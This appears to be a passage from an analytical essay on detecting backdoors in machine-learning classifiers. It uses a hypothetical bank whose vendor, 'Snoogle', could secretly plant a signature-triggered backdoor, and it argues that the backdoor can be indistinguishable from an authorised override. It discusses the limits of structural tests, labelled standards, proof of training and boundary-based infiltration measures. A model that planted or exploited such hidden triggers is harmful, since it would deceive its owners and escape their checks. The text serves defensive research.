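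The defences also rely on the rules of the game, under which the attacker may alter only a tiny share of the answers and honest inputs are random. An honest input very rarely lands on an unusual exception, so if the defender finds that the given input does, the attacker is almost certainly responsible.

A bank may have exceptions of its own. Suppose it has told Snoogle to approve loans to one particular hospital, regardless of the other figures in the application. A learner trained only on typical applications would probably predict a refusal, so the defence would flag the hospital's application. The flag would correctly identify the answer as exceptional, but it would not show who asked for the exception.

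### The same signature from two people

The signature backdoor is a simpler example of the same problem. Suppose the bank wants its lending manager to be able to overrule the classifier, so it asks Snoogle to add a signature check. The manager generates the keys and keeps the signing key. When the manager signs an application, the classifier approves it, and the bank would call this ordinary intake.

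Now suppose that the bank never asked for a signature check, and Snoogle secretly added one and kept the signing key. If both signers draw their keys from the same distribution, the two classifiers could be identical, and so could the signed applications. Any test that receives only the classifier and the application must then treat the two cases alike, even though the signature marks an authorised decision in one and is part of a fraud in the other. The argument holds without any cryptographic assumption, even for a test with unlimited time. Its only premise is that the two cases should get different verdicts.

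Whoever holds a certain key can control each classifier's output. A defender of structural tests could reply that this shared property is important, and the bank would certainly want to know about it. But knowing that somebody could control the classifier is not enough for the bank to determine whether a particular signed application is an intrusion.

Perhaps, then, intrusion is a relation between an input, a system and a key holder. On this account, an input is an intrusion if three conditions hold:

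- The key holder can control the system's output much better than anyone could feasibly do without the key.
- The key holder used this ability to produce the input.
- The system's owner did not give the key holder permission to do so.

Backdoor strength, as Bogdanov and colleagues define it, is one way to measure the first condition. It depends only on what different people can compute, so it doesn't involve their preferences, but it isn't a property of the weights alone. It can't identify an intrusion without the other conditions, because an honest trainer who planted a vector to prove ownership would have the same advantage as a malicious trainer.

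The random Fourier features backdoor is a problem for this account. The backdoor's strength is less than one, so it fails the first condition even if Snoogle planted it on purpose and sold the triggers. We could conclude that these triggers are no worse than ordinary adversarial examples, or we could look for a different measure of control that reflects Snoogle's ability to alter any application without a search.

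Adversarial examples raise a further problem because they involve no key. One customer might search for a loan amount that flips the classifier's answer, while another might simply need to borrow that amount. If their other details match, the two applications are identical, and only how each customer chose the amount could make one of them a manipulation. An account of intrusion that covers such cases must include the history of the input as well as that of the model.

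### Adding a standard of correct answers

If the bank knows the correct answer to an application, it can compare that answer with the classifier's, and no cryptographic construction can hide a difference between them. But the comparison also catches ordinary mistakes, which may be much more common.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of honest applications, and 1 application in 1,000 is a trigger that produces a wrong answer. Then 100,000 applications will include about 1,000 honest errors and 100 triggers, so only about 9 per cent of the applications the comparison flags will be triggers. The comparison will also miss anyone who bought an approval they already deserved.

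The bank rarely has the correct answers in time. It has to make a loan before it can learn whether the customer repays, and if it refuses the loan, it never learns whether the customer would have repaid. The mitigators that assume simple true labels avoid this delay, but they don't show whether an input was a trigger.

A standard of this kind also reflects preferences. Whether a customer repays is a fact, but the bank chose to predict repayment. A lender that cared more about profit might want to approve some customers who are likely to pay late and owe extra fees.

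The bank could instead collect examples that investigators have labelled as triggers. Kaneko's theorem then applies if the backdoor came from poisoned labels and the bank has as many examples as the attacker used. The bank can train a detector that runs without referring to anyone's wishes, but the detector still depends on the standard investigators used to decide which inputs were triggers.

### Adding the history of the model

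Evidence of how a model was made can also help. The original key would expose the backdoor in the altered circuit, and proof that Snoogle used random numbers supplied by the bank would rule out the random Fourier features backdoor.

Such checks test facts that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether Snoogle used the bank's random numbers. The bank's preferences matter when it decides which training procedure to order, because a departure from the procedure is a breach only relative to that order. If the bank had ordered a model with a signature check for its manager, a proof of training would confirm that the signature check belongs there.

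Critch's measure is more useful once the bank has a record of the classifier's history. Suppose the bank draws a boundary around the classifier on the day of delivery and records everything that enters through the application form. If a hacker later makes a change to the weights that the recorded inputs don't explain, infiltration rises above zero. The bank can detect the change by comparing the weights with the copy it saved on the first day, without consulting anyone's preferences.

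The comparison also flags an authorised update by the bank's engineers, unless the bank draws the boundary to include them. It misses everything Snoogle planted before delivery, because that was already part of V when the record began.

One reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* thought that a theory of boundaries should ask "what is an effective set of boundaries given our situation and our goal?" instead of beginning with fixed ones. That seems to be the right question for the classifier, because the bank's choice of where to draw the boundary, and from what date, determines which changes count as breaches.

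*agent membranes and causal distance* takes the opposite view, that boundaries do not necessarily depend on preferences. Its example is a "computational membrane", a computer system that verifies the information it receives and signs the information it sends. The bank could build one by accepting only applications that a branch has signed. The signature would show where each application came from, but a branch could still unknowingly sign one that contains a trigger.

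Snoogle's backdoor also verifies its inputs and activates only when the signature is valid. The bank's membrane and Snoogle's backdoor could have the same code except for the verification key. To know which of the two it has, the bank must find out who holds the matching signing key and whether it ever agreed to trust that person.
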